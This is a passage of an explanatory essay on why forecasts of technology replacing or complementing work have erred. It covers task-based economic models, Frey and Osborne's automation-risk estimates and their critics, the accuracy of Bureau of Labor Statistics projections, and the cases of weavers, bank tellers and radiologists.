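# Why forecasters misjudge whether new technologies replace or complement existing work

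## What does it mean for a technology to replace work or to complement it?

A new technology replaces human work when it reduces employers' demand for that work, and complements it when it increases that demand. Forecasters have tried for about a century to predict which effect a given machine will have, and they have erred in both directions. Some occupations they said would disappear kept growing, and some workers who expected a machine to help them lost their living to it. Part of the difficulty is that people use "replace" for tasks, jobs and earnings, which often don't change together.

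A technology can replace many of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker, as happened with many bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States. In 1980 these clerks spent much of their time on work that follows fixed rules, such as recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and compiling tables. Over the next four decades computers took over much of that work. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of clerks fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 39 per cent, from $13.07 to $18.17. The totals alone do not prove that software caused the fall in employment, but the rise in pay would be surprising if computers had simply made the clerks redundant.

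The opposite happened to stock and inventory clerks, who also did rule-bound work that computers could take over, such as computing prices and updating inventories. Their number nearly tripled, from 0.54 to 1.48 million, and their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to whether the remaining tasks required expertise, meaning skill that is scarce and better paid. They also consider it plausible that bookkeeping lost jobs because customers wanted only a limited amount more of it as it got cheaper. Under either explanation, a forecaster in 1980 who looked only at how much of each job a computer could do would have expected similar outcomes for both occupations.

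A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling one bank statement. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. The plumber in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), for example, fixes pipes but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the problem to the customer. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. As the two kinds of clerk show, exposure alone is a poor guide to what happens to employment.

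Substitution means that a technology does work that people used to do, so employers want less human work at a given wage. Complementarity means that a technology makes human work more valuable, so employers want more of it at a given wage. The definitions hold the wage fixed because a change in demand can affect pay, headcount or both. If employers want more bookkeepers, mostly pay rises when few people can do the job, and mostly headcount rises when almost anyone can. One technology can both replace and complement work in the same job, for example by taking over a bookkeeper's ledger entries and making their judgement about suspicious invoices more valuable.

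### Machines and labour as two inputs

Economists have usually put all this into a single equation, in which an economy (or a firm) makes output Y from capital K, meaning machines, buildings and software, and labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production, and 1 − a is the weight of labour. The exponent ρ (rho), which can be at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. It is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price changes by one per cent. When σ is close to zero, the inputs are like vans and drivers, and a second van is useless without a second driver. When σ is very large, a firm can swap one input for the other freely. Economists call the two inputs gross complements if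 σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose that a = 0.5, that there is one unit of labour, and that the stock of machines grows from 1 to 10. At the start output is 1 whatever the value of σ, and half of it goes to labour. The marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from a little more labour and also the wage in a competitive market, is 0.5. With ten units of machines, the outcome depends on σ:

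| σ | ρ | Output | Labour's share of income | Marginal product of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 91% | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 24% | 1.04 |

For σ = 0.5, the bracket in the equation is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Labour's share is its term divided by the bracket, 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Nearly all the income goes to labour because it is still scarce while machines have become plentiful. For σ = 2, the bracket is 0.5 × 3.16 + 0.5 = 2.08, and output is 2.08 squared, or about 4.3. Output grows far more because machines can do much of what workers do, but labour's share is only 0.5/2.08, or about 24%.

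In the last column, the wage more than triples when the inputs are gross complements, and it still doubles when they are gross substitutes. Even if machines and people were perfectly interchangeable (ρ = 1), the wage would stay at 0.5. The term "gross substitutes" therefore describes how the two inputs divide the income, and it does not imply that more machines make workers poorer.

This does not depend on the numbers chosen, either. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Modeling Automation* (2018) shows that whenever doubling both inputs doubles output, a one per cent improvement in machines raises the wage by s/σ per cent, where s is capital's share of income, and this is always positive. If automation is instead described as making workers more productive, each one per cent improvement changes the wage by 1 − s/σ per cent, which is negative only if σ is smaller than s. Capital's share is 0.3 to 0.4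 and most estimates of σ (as of 2018) are between 0.5 and 1, so on those estimates the wage still rises. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo had already found that industrial robots lowered wages and employment in the American districts that used them.

### Letting machines take over tasks

The equation leaves out the fact that a machine can take work away from people. Acemoglu and Restrepo replace it with a task model, in which production consists of a range of tasks, ordered from 0 to 1 by people's increasing advantage over machines. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. The model defines automation as an increase in I.

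Within a task, machine and worker are perfect substitutes. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the example of a welding robot, which for the purpose of welding car parts is as good as a person. Across tasks they are not, since no amount of welding makes up for a car that nobody has designed. In the simplest version of the model, with σ = 1, output is

Y = B (K/I)^I (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

Here K/I is the capital available for each automated task, L/(1 − I) is the labour available for each remaining task, and B reflects how productive capital and labour are at their tasks. Labour's share of income is 1 − I. Automation changes the weights on capital and labour, which were constants in the older equation.

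Suppose people and machines are equally productive at every task that both can do, so that B = 1, and the economy has one unit of labour and two of capital. If automation moves I from 0.5 to 0.6, output rises by 5 per cent, from 2.83 to 2.97, but labour's share drops from 50 to 40 per cent and the wage falls by 16 per cent, from 1.41 to 1.19. With twenty units of capital instead of two, the same step raises output by 32 per cent, and the wage rises from 4.47 to 4.73. Workers lose the same tasks in both economies, but automating those tasks saves more where capital is plentiful. Before the change, a machine costs a twentieth as much as a worker per task in that economy, compared with half as much in the economy with little capital.

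Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks the displacement effect, and the gain from cheaper production and larger output the productivity effect. The displacement effect always lowers demand for labour and the productivity effect always raises it, so the effect on wages depends on which is larger. Contrary to most popular discussion, the technologies most dangerous to workers are therefore what they call "so-so" ones, which are good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to save much. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) gives the example of automated customer service, which replaced many human agents with a service that most people consider poor.

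The value of σ also matters less in the task model. In the two-input equation, better machines reduce labour's share only if σ is above 1, so the future of work seemed to depend on its true value. According to Restrepo, automation lowers labour's share in the firms that adopt it whether σ is above or below 1.

The example has a fixed stock of machines and only one kind of worker, so it doesn't show that automation usually makes workers as a whole poorer. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) assumes instead that firms can get as much capital as they like at a constant price, and that workers differ in skill. Under those assumptions, automation always raises the average wage but can still lower the wage of the group that loses its tasks. The evidence is consistent with at least the second of these results. Across 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, when a group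 lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by about 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person by about 8 per cent. Because the comparison is between groups, it cannot show how many of them became poorer in absolute terms.

New technologies also create tasks at which people are better than machines, such as programming or database design. Without these new tasks, people would by now be crowded into a small remainder of old ones. This reinstatement effect increases the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo track all three effects with an identity in which the wage bill, which is everything that employers pay for labour, equals value added times labour's share. The productivity effect raises value added, while displacement lowers labour's share and reinstatement raises it.

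Applied to American industries, the method gives a near balance from 1947 to 1987, when displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement added 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement added only 0.35 per cent. The two economists did not count tasks but inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that input prices cannot explain, treating a fall as automation and a rise as new tasks. Anything else that changes labour's share, such as a change in firms' power to set prices, would also affect the figures. The difference between the two periods is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are less reliable.

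Their historical example is the mechanisation of American farming. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Meanwhile, economic activity moved into industry, which used far more labour for each dollar of output. Labour's share of industrial income also rose, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890, and national demand for labour increased. A forecaster in 1850 could therefore have been right that reapers would reduce labour's share of farm income but wrong to conclude that the country would need fewer workers.

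### What a forecast has to state

Many well-known forecasts are too vague to be proved right or wrong. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who wrote in 1965 that machines were making human labour "gradually" redundant, and the economist Wassily Leontief, who told a newspaper in 1983 that "more and more workers will be replaced by machines". Neither said by when this would happen. Leontief did name a measure, since he doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Heilbroner's "redundant" could refer to jobs, to pay or to the range of things that only people can do. High employment forty years after Leontief's remark counts against both forecasts, but either could still be defended by saying that the process is slower than expected.

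The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, counted 1,663,800 of these jobs in 2023 and projected a fall of 5 per cent, or 83,900 jobs, by 2033, which anyone can check against that year's count.

To judge a forecast fairly, we therefore need to know what the forecaster said would happen, who said it, for which measure (employment, wages or tasks), and by what date. The source matters because a speculation in an interview and a statistical agency's projection should not be given the same weight, even if the wording is similar. Without a date, later figures can show only which way things have gone so far. If the forecast doesn't specify a measure, almost any outcome will fit some reading of it, as the bookkeepers' record would have.

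Even a precise forecast has to be checked carefully. The Bureau's count for 2023 is about half a million higher than Autor and Thompson's estimate for 2018, most likely because the two use different statistics rather than because bookkeeping employment grew sharply in between. Comparing the Bureau's projection with the other series would therefore make it look badly wrong from the start. The projection also covers only the number of jobs, so whether the clerks' pay keeps rising until 2033, as it did after 1980, won't show whether the projection was right.

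## How accurate have forecasts of job loss from automation been?

The best-known forecast of automation comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers. Other researchers soon applied its scores for each occupation to jobs in Finland, Japan, South Africa and dozens of other countries. These scores make the forecast partly checkable, but it gives only a loose timeframe and estimates the risk of automation rather than job losses.

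### From 70 labels to 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and rates the abilities, skills and knowledge they require. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about labelling and decided whether computers could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. They labelled 37 as automatable, including accountants, taxi drivers and fast-food cooks, and 33 as not automatable, including surgeons, plumbers and waiters.

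Next they picked nine O*NET ratings to represent what they saw as the obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. They then fitted a statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier) that relates the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a number f, which varies smoothly with the ratings, and converts it into a probability:

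P = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 0.85 gives 0.7, and an f of 2.2 gives 0.9.

Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, over a hundred random splits. Given one automatable and one non-automatable occupation, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time, so the labels follow a pattern in the ratings. But the test compares labels only with other labels, and the model would score just as well if the experts had made the same mistake throughout.

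Finally, they applied the model to all 702 occupations for which they had data and called those with a probability of at least 0.7 "high risk". These occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers in 2010. Another 19 per cent worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent in occupations below 0.3.

The 47 per cent is therefore the share of workers whose occupation scored above a cutoff. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. They described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and they expected this for most workers in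 transport and logistics. Such statements gave readers some reason to mistake the figure for a forecast of job losses.

### How much depends on the labels and the cut-off

The model's estimates all depend on the 70 labels, and some of these are hard to defend. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point to accountants and auditors, whose O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, advising management and designing record-keeping systems. It is hard to see how the experts concluded that computers could do all of this. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data existed, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

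The results also conflict with Frey and Osborne's own account of what holds automation back. They treated dexterity as an obstacle, yet occupations that need more manual dexterity received higher probabilities on average. Coelli and Borland found a similar pattern with simpler models and think the labels are the likely cause. They also doubt Frey and Osborne's prediction that automation would come in two waves with a plateau in between. Frey and Osborne predicted this because they read the probabilities as a rough timeline and few occupations had middling scores. But a model of this kind tends to push scores towards 0 and 1 when about half of its examples carry each label, so the gap in the middle is probably weak evidence of a future plateau.

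The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary too, and Coelli and Borland calculated how the headline changes when it moves. They did this for the original probabilities and for two simpler models (logit models) that they fitted to the same labels:

| Cut-off | Original probabilities | Linear logit | Extended logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
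| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

(The figure at the original cutoff of 0.7 is 48 here rather than 47, probably because of small differences in the employment data.) With the same labels and ratings, the share of American workers at high risk can range from a sixth to nearly two-thirds, depending on the cutoff. The experts had labelled maids and housekeeping cleaners, a large occupation, as not automatable, yet the occupation scored 0.69 and narrowly missed being counted in the 47 per cent.

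In *Revisiting the risk of automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2017) put the share of American jobs at risk much lower, at 9 per cent. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they do at work, estimated how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a probability for each worker. They argued that people in the same occupation do different things, so a high-risk occupation can contain many safe jobs.

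According to Coelli and Borland, the two figures differ mainly because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and covers a limited set of tasks, so it loses many of the differences between occupations. If half the workers in a group have a probability of 0.95 and half 0.05, and the survey cannot tell them apart, everyone gets about 0.5 and nobody passes 0.7, although their jobs haven't changed. The 9 per cent figure is also based on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any errors in their labels affect it too, and it isn't independent evidence that the risk is small.

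### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with employment in 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the rest. If the risk category made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The full probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk category did. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, which is unlikely to be chance, but the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth.

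Most of this modest success came from a way of sorting jobs that economists had already used for about a decade before 2013. They classified jobs by whether the work is routine, meaning that it follows set rules, and by whether it is mainly manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical and sales work, grew by about 1 per cent over the five years, while the other three kinds grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment in the high-risk category, but only 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive employment. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for the kind of work, the effect of the probabilities shrank from 6.6 to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast's new claim was that machine learning would take over non-routine work as well, but there was little sign of this in employment by 2018. For example, employment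 of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated as high-risk, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) reached a more favourable result. Between 2010 and 2019, Frey and Osborne's scores accounted for 18.5 per cent of the variation in occupations' growth. The official US projections accounted for 25.6 per cent on their own, and adding the scores raised this by 8.3 percentage points. Atalay covered nine years instead of five and used broader occupational groups, in which the erratic movements of small occupations tend to cancel out. The two results are compatible because Atalay measured how much the scores added to the official projections, not how much they added to a measure of routine work. The scores have a correlation of 0.79 with that measure. They contained useful information, but a forecaster could have got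 much of it by asking how routine each job was.

In later years the high-risk occupations did worse. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared employment in 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. The gap between high and low risk is clearly wider than before 2018, but the evidence is weaker. The comparison covers only 70 occupations, all from a list of those for which Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most or least useful, and the period includes the pandemic. The averages also give all occupations equal weight, whatever their size. Without fashion models, whose employment rose by 131 per cent, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6 per cent.

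Frey and Osborne claimed that machines would become able to do certain jobs. Employment growth before 2018 and decline after 2019 don't directly test that claim. An occupation can grow while machines take over many of its tasks if the population grows or customers buy more of the service. It can also shrink because of a recession, a new law or foreign competition. The forecast's "decade or two" runs to about 2033, so the early results could not have refuted it.

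The Chicago data also allow a rough but more direct test, based on what machines have since learned to do. Each of the 70 occupations has an "AI applicability" score, which other researchers calculated from 200,000 conversations with Copilot and which reflects how much of the work the assistant could help with successfully. Of the 16 occupations that Frey and Osborne rated low-risk, 12 score 0.34 or more, including writers, editors and mathematicians. Of the 36 they rated high-risk, 21 score 0.03 or less, including roofers, dishwashers and tyre repairers. For this technology, their ranking was often the wrong way round. They had thought it unlikely that jobs requiring much creative intelligence would be automated "in the next decades". The scores measure help with a job, not the ability to do all of it, and they don't cover robots, but Frey and Osborne's view of which human abilities would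 resist computers the longest has held up poorly.

### The occupations that writers named as doomed

Other writers on automation have named particular occupations instead of calculating the share of jobs at risk. In a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) collected 27 occupations that widely cited works had presented as vulnerable to robots and AI, from truck drivers and cashiers to lawyers and translators. Total employment in these occupations rose from 31.2 million in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, an increase of 7.5 per cent, slightly more than the 6.6 per cent for all occupations.

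Some occupations lose a large share of their jobs, but these declines rarely involve many workers at once. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, 81 lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. Handel and many others read Frey and Osborne as predicting the loss of 47 per cent of all jobs within twenty years, which would have been a complete break with this record.

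The Bureau's own projections for the 27 occupations look excellent in total, at 7.8 per cent growth against the actual 7.5. But this is partly luck, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The table shows some of the individual results, with growth over the previous decade for comparison. (The figures for 1999–2009 leave out the self-employed.)

| Occupation | 1999–2009 | 2008–18, projected | 2008–18, actual |
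|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Surgeons | −8.0% | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Labourers and material movers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |
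| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |

For the five occupations in the table that had already shrunk, a forecaster who simply repeated the previous decade's figure would have come closer than the Bureau did. The rule isn't a general one, though. It would have failed badly for loan officers, financial advisers and translators, and also for welders, whose number fell by 17 per cent in the first decade and then barely changed, as the Bureau had projected. (Translators' fortunes changed later, and their employment fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024.)

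A forecast can correctly predict that jobs will disappear but be wrong about the cause, as happened with telemarketers. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 0.99 probability of automation, and by 2018 half of the jobs had gone. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics attribute the loss mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which made it harder to reach people by phone. The Bureau's own projections were less accurate than Frey and Osborne's, and its next set was further off. In 2010, according to Atalay, it expected telemarketing jobs to grow by 7 per cent over the decade, but they fell by almost half.

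### Did programmers disappear or change their title?

A 41 per cent fall in the number of computer programmers may overstate the jobs lost to automation or offshoring, because official statistics count programmers separately from software developers. Programmers mostly write code, while developers have more varied duties, including software design (Fortune, 2025). If employers gave the same people a new title, or statisticians moved them to another category, the number of programmers would fall without anyone losing their job. *How many programmers are there?*, a post on the computing history blog The Computer Boys, makes this argument about the decline after 2000, citing the growing number of official categories for computer work.

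Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give the argument some support. Between 2008 and 2018, programming lost 176,000 jobs, while the number of software engineers working on applications rose by 429,000, or 83 per cent. The Bureau had projected a rise of 34 per cent. It was very wrong about how jobs would divide among programmers and the two official kinds of software engineer, but almost exactly right about the total, which grew from 1.336 million in 2008 to 1.616 million in 2018, against a projection of 1.619 million.

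Relabelling could produce this pattern, but so could a real shift in which employers stopped hiring people who only write code and hired people who also design software. Handel evidently thought the decline was at least partly real, because the study kept programmers on its list of the largest job losses after removing occupations thought to have shrunk through changes in how jobs were classified. The Bureau's researchers expected a further decline after 2019 and attributed it mostly to offshoring. Relabelling may still explain a good part of the fall, but the totals cannot show how much. They do show that demand for people who make software was not collapsing before 2018.

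Counts of programming jobs depend on how the occupation is defined. Fortune reported in 2025 that programming jobs had fallen to about half of their dot-com peak of more than 700,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* lists 121,200 jobs in 2024, roughly a third of the number Fortune's figures imply.

### The record of the official projections

The Bureau's projections cover every occupation and all causes of change, so they are a useful standard for judging other forecasts. According to Atalay, the Bureau first projects population, output and the share of people in work or looking for it. From these it estimates demand for each industry's output and the number of workers needed to meet it. It then divides each industry's workers among occupations, using a table of each occupation's typical share. In scheduled air transport, for instance, flight attendants made up 25.8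 per cent of workers in 2019.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that, for 2008 to 2018, it had correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or decline 78 per cent of the time. Always projecting growth would have been right less often, since about 58 per cent of the occupations in Handel's longer series grew between 1999 and 2018. The Bureau was right only 52 per cent of the time about whether an occupation would grow faster than the economy as a whole. The Bureau also found that its projections were slightly better than those of a naive model based on each occupation's share of employment. Its projections were closer for 413 detailed occupations, and the model's were closer for 324.

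Rosenthal (1999), the official then in charge of the Bureau's projections, concluded in a review, *The quality of BLS projections*, that they had captured broad occupational trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time. The projections are particularly weak on the size of changes. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that they have understated the overall shift between occupations by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists, for example, grew by 553 per cent when the Bureau had projected 23 per cent, although some of that growth may again be relabelling, since the occupation was new to the statistics.

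This caution is partly deliberate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for a new technology only where it finds convincing evidence of a change, and otherwise assumes that technology will affect jobs at about the same pace as in the past. It says this assumption has generally held up well, in part because employers and workers need time to learn how to use new tools. The Bureau warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than it has historically.

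## Which workers were expected to be replaced and were not?

Weavers, bank tellers and radiologists are probably the most commonly cited counterexamples to forecasts of mass job loss. In each case a machine took over what looked like the core of the job, and employment grew anyway. But they are not equally good examples. Employment in factory weaving grew while machines took over nearly all the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of bank tellers grew until about 2010 but has since fallen by more than 40 per cent. For radiologists, the record covers only ten years.

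### Weavers on power looms

Power looms cut the labour in each yard of cloth by 98 per cent during the nineteenth century, yet factories came to employ more weavers, according to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015). Because each yard took only a fiftieth of the labour, the number of weavers could hold steady only if people bought fifty times as much cloth. Bessen argues that competition forced mills to pass their savings on as lower prices, and that demand for cloth rose sharply in response. He points out elsewhere that employment in textiles and steel grew rapidly during the century, although output per worker grew faster there than in farming, whose share of employment fell.

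Weavers' wages rose sharply in the late nineteenth century compared with those of other workers. Bessen argues that as looms did more of the work, the skills they could not replace, such as coordinating work across several looms, became more valuable. But factory wages had stagnated for decades until technical skills and training became standardised, so someone who started in an early mill may have seen little of the increase.

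The case is weaker than it looks because Bessen includes only factory weaving jobs, and some of these replaced the work of handloom weavers, who lost their living to the same machine. *Toil and Technology* gives no headcounts, so it doesn't show how much the total number of weavers rose, or when.

Bessen does not quote anyone at the time who predicted that factories would soon need no weavers. Writing in Slate (2013), Bessen says that people have predicted mass unemployment from technology at least since Karl Marx, but that prediction is about the whole economy and has no date. The weavers are good evidence that employment can grow while machines take over almost all the labour needed to make a product, but not that a particular forecaster was wrong.

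### Bank tellers and cash machines

Several forecasts made at the time about bank tellers were badly wrong. The first American cash machine began work at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) puts the number of machines in the United States at about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. They handed out cash and took deposits, which had been two of the tellers' most common tasks.

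The Bureau of Labor Statistics at first projected that the number of bank tellers would rise by 5 per cent between 1984 and 1995, compared with 15 per cent for all employment (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, 1985, *Occupational employment projections*). It expected office automation to slow the growth of many clerical jobs.

A decade later the outlook for bank tellers was much worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Fading Traditions* ranked the job fourth among the ten fastest-shrinking, apparently based on the Bureau's projections for 1994 to 2005. It projected a fall of 27 per cent, or 152,000 jobs, and attributed this to bank mergers and cash machines. The forecast was reasonable at the time. Morisi (1996), writing in the Bureau's journal, described an industry that managed growing assets with fewer workers and had raised productivity by 10.8 per cent in a single year. Morisi attributed the job losses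 to bank failures and mergers, and thought cash machines might have contributed.

The table compares four of these projections with later counts. (The figure for 1994 is the one at which a loss of 152,000 jobs comes to 27 per cent.)

| Period | Tellers at the start | Projected for the end | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–95 | 493,000 | 517,000 | about 560,000 (1994) |
| 1994–2005 | about 560,000 | about 410,000 | 558,000 (2004) |
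| 2006–16 | 608,000 | 689,000 | 502,700 (2016) |
| 2016–26 | 502,700 | 461,000 | 339,200 (2025) |

The 2004 count in *Bank Teller*, an Encyclopedia.com entry that cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics, implies that almost no teller jobs disappeared over the decade when more than a quarter were expected to. The Bureau was still projecting a loss of 31,000 tellers between 1998 and 2008, but their number passed 600,000 instead.

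By then the Bureau had changed its forecast. Its handbook entry *Tellers*, which starts from the 2006 count, projected 13 per cent growth because banks were opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls and keeping them open longer. Employment instead fell by 17 per cent, based on the 2016 count that CareerPlanner, a careers site, reproduces from a later edition. That edition projected a further fall of 8 per cent by 2026, but the actual fall had reached 33 per cent by 2025. The forecasters seem to have assumed that banks would keep doing what they had done in the previous few years, so they missed the change in direction both times.

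### Why cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers

According to Bessen, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in the average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent as banks competed for market share. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time dealing with customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell profitable services.

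The figures in this famous explanation imply a small fall in the number of tellers in cities. When the average branch went from 20 tellers to 13, banks needed 54 per cent more branches to employ the same number of tellers. The number of branches rose by only 43 per cent, which leaves about 7 per cent fewer tellers. New branches therefore offset most of the loss in cities, and the modest national increase must have come from somewhere else or from differences between the statistics.

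It is also uncertain how many of the new branches were due to the machines. Morisi notes that in 1980 Congress began removing limits on the interest banks could pay, which set off fierce competition for depositors. Banks might have opened many of those branches anyway.

The longer record should make us cautious about saying that cash machines created teller jobs. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. Combined with the official count for 1984, these figures suggest that nearly two-thirds of the increase came between 1970 and 1984, when the machines were still fairly rare. The number of tellers grew by only 23 per cent from 1984 to 2006, as the machines became common.

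If the remaining tasks became more valuable, tellers' pay should have risen, but Bessen gives no pay figures for them. Their official median pay was $22,140 in 2006 and $43,030 in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures put it at 78 per cent of the median for all occupations in 2020, and it had reached 84 per cent by 2025, even as the number of tellers fell. The same happened with bookkeepers. This fits Bessen's account, but it could equally reflect the shortage of low-paid workers after the pandemic.

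### Did mobile banking cause the later fall?

In June 2011 President Obama used the cash machine as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers. Conversable Economist cites the remark as a common mistake, and about the previous forty years Obama was indeed wrong. But the number of tellers had just begun to fall. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the Bureau's household survey that leaves out part-time tellers, gives these figures:

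| Year | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 274,000 |
| 2007 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 283,000 |
| 2016 | 235,000 |
| 2019 | 241,000 |
| 2021 | 173,000 |
| 2023 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 183,000 |

Single years in a survey like this are unreliable, but a fall of 45 per cent since 2010 is far too large to be noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which uses a broader count, shows a similar fall, with 339,200 jobs in 2025, 44 per cent below 2006. The Bureau projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035.

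The popular explanation is in the title of a post by Oks (2026), *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. The Bureau similarly says that the growth of branches used to drive the growth of teller jobs, but that online tools such as mobile cheque deposit now give customers less reason to visit a branch. This would explain why the earlier adjustment stopped working. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks could open more, but there is little point in opening more branches for customers who bank at home.

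The fall in teller jobs roughly fits the timing of the iPhone, but the evidence doesn't single out the phone as the cause. According to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019), the United States had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. Teller employment had fallen by about a sixth by then, so the early losses came from fewer tellers per branch rather than branch closures. Mobile deposits could have caused this by shortening queues, but so could cost-cutting after the financial crisis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was also already listing debit cards, direct deposit of wages, and telephone and internet banking as reasons for fewer branch visits in the edition with projections starting from 2006, before the iPhone could have had an effect.

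The number of full-time tellers fell fastest between 2019 and 2021, dropping by 28 per cent. The pandemic kept people out of branches and probably also led many of them to start using banking apps, so the effects of the pandemic and the apps are hard to separate.

Measuring the effect of mobile banking properly would require comparing banks or towns where customers adopted it early with otherwise similar ones where they adopted it late. Neither the Bureau's explanation nor the national totals include such a comparison. The most plausible reading is that remote banking in general prevented the growth from resuming, and that smartphones were an important but unmeasured part of this. Automation inside the branch is also continuing, and the Bureau expects video kiosks, through which one teller can serve several branches, and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers further.

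Teller employment fell below 410,000 only after 2016, though forecasters in the 1990s had expected it to be at that level in 2005. Anyone who relied on that forecast to choose a career would have been misled for at least a decade.

### Radiologists and Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2025 he clarified that he had meant only image analysis, and said that radiologists would work with AI in future.

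Unlike many forecasts of automation, this one gave dates, and the later one arrived in 2026. It combined a prediction about a task with advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if radiologists were going to lose most of their work.

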